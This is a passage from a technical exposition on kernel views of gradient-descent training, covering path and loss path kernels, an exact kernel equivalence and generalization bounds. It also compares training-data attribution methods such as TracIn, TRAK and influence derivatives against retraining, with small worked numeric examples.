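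Domingos acknowledges that these weights depend on the input x, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine. In the two-stage run with labels (1, 0), the first training example's weight is 0.432 when x is the test point and 0.476 when x is that example itself. The kernel also depends on how long training continues after the model has fitted its data, because the kernel keeps growing while the weights shrink to compensate.

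A path kernel also differs from a coupling operator in that its formula needs the residuals from the whole run, which G and D don't contain. The two also give different attributions. In the two-stage run, the path formula attributes 0.899 of the test displacement to the first example and −0.024 to the second, while the rows of G attribute 0.875 to the first and nothing to the second, whose prediction matched its label at the start. The second example's prediction moves away from its label during stage two only because the first example still has a residual. The path formula attributes the resulting push back to the second example, while G includes it in the first example's effect.

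*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* removes the approximation of infinitely small steps. Within each step, it keeps the training gradients fixed, as real gradient descent does, and averages the test gradient along the straight line between the old and new parameters. This gives the exact change in the prediction. The example weights no longer depend on the test input, but they depend on the step, so the result is in general a sum of kernel machines, one per step.

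These reduce to a single kernel machine if the loss derivatives stay constant during training. This holds for cross-entropy if we treat the log-probabilities as the network's outputs, since the derivative of the loss is then always −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The softmax then becomes part of the network instead of the loss, so the kernel is that of the log-probabilities rather than the raw scores, and it changes during training even in a very wide network.

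In tests on synthetic data with three classes, the exact path kernel reproduced a small ReLU network's outputs to machine precision, using 100 evaluation points per training step. The MNIST test with a convolutional network required the parameters from every training step. Using one evaluation point per step gave visibly wrong predictions, and a close match required 200 points per step.

Another way to get constant weights is to put the loss derivatives inside the kernel. The loss path kernel integrates the dot product of two examples' loss gradients, and it gives the identity

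$$\ell(w_T,z) = \ell(w_0,z) - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n K_T(z,z_i), \qquad K_T(z,z') = \int_0^T \nabla\ell(w_t,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z')\,dt.$$

It needs only one number per pair of examples, however many outputs the network has. However, it describes the loss on a test example rather than the prediction, and we can calculate it only if we know the test label.

*Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kernel to bound the gap between test and training loss. An earlier bound of this type required the largest value over infinitely many kernels, one for each possible training set, which nobody can compute. The paper shows that replacing one of the n training examples moves the parameters by at most order 1/n, so kernels from different training sets stay close. Its bound requires only the training set and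 depends on the size of the training loss gradients along the run.

For non-convex losses, the stability estimate by itself grows exponentially with training time. Combining it with a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is avoids this growth in the final bound. For a ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10, the bound correlates well with the true generalization gap. It concerns average loss, so it cannot replace an operator for individual predictions.

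### The effect of one training example

In attribution, the true effect of one training example on a test prediction is the change in that prediction when the model is retrained without the example. Retraining for every example takes too much compute, so most methods estimate the effect from the original run.

At each saved checkpoint, TracIn multiplies the learning rate by the dot product of the training example's loss gradient and the test example's, then sums the results over checkpoints. This sum is a coarse version of the loss path kernel. TRAK linearises the network at its final parameters, compresses the gradients with random projections and averages over several trained models. Its scores contain the compressed operator given above, multiplied by a factor for how badly the model still fits each training example. Unrolling methods differentiate the final prediction through all the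 training steps.

Even with a constant kernel, these estimates can differ greatly from the results of retraining. For example, we can train the model with three parameters and two training points on the labels (1, 0), starting from zero, and ask how removing the second example would change the test prediction.

| Estimate | Change at time 1 | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over the path, as in TracIn | 0 | 0 |
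| Share of the starting residual, from G | 0 | 0 |
| Derivative with respect to the example's weight | −0.037 | 0 |
| Retraining without the example | −0.063 | −0.25 |

The sum over the path is zero because the kernel value between the second example and the test point is zero. The share from G is zero because the model predicts the second example correctly at the start. The second example still affects the test prediction, because training on it keeps its own prediction at 0 while the model fits the first example. The derivative is nonzero at time 1, but it gives only about 60 per cent of this effect. At the end of training the derivative is also zero, because the model fits both labels exactly for any positive weight on the second example.

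For a constant kernel, the operator gives the correct answer at the end of training. Suppose the model trained without the example predicts $\hat y_i$ for it. Adding the example with the label $\hat y_i$ would change nothing, so adding it with its real label changes the test prediction by

$$A_i\,(y_i - \hat y_i).$$

In the example this is −0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.25, which is the effect of including the second example. If the model starts at zero and $K_{SS}$ is invertible, we can find the error $y_i - \hat y_i$ without retraining by dividing the i-th entry of $K_{SS}^{-1}y$ by the i-th diagonal entry of $K_{SS}^{-1}$, which here gives (−1/3) / (2/3) = −0.5. We therefore need only one matrix inverse to compute how removing any one example affects any test prediction.

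If the kernel changes during training, no such shortcut exists. Litman and Guo split the effect of replacing one example into two terms. One is the change in that example's starting output gradient, multiplied by the matching part of G. The other is the difference between the G matrices of the two training sets, which requires a second training run. In the three-parameter example, replacing the second training point's vector with zeros removes the point but leaves its starting output gradient unchanged, so the entire effect is in the term that requires the second run.

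They also give the exact derivative with respect to an example's weight, without retraining. It uses a vector p with one entry per parameter, which starts at the end of the run as the gradient of the test prediction and goes backward according to

$$\frac{dp}{d\tau} = H\,p,$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. If we lower the weight of example j slightly, the test prediction changes in proportion to the integral of $p\cdot\nabla\ell_j$ over the run. H contains the second derivatives of the network, so this calculation accounts for changes in the kernel, which the recorded operator leaves out. Applied to the label in the single-neuron network, the same method gives the slope of 1.33 that we found by retraining.

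Each test prediction takes one backward run, with a product involving H at every step. The full matrix of influences between n training examples takes n backward solves, because Litman and Guo's formula starts each example's vector p from a different gradient, although they write that a single solve gives the whole matrix.

The derivative describes the effect of only small changes in an example's weight. Litman and Guo write the effect of removing an example as this derivative plus an integral of second derivatives over the weights between full and zero. In the last column of the table, that integral accounts for the entire effect.
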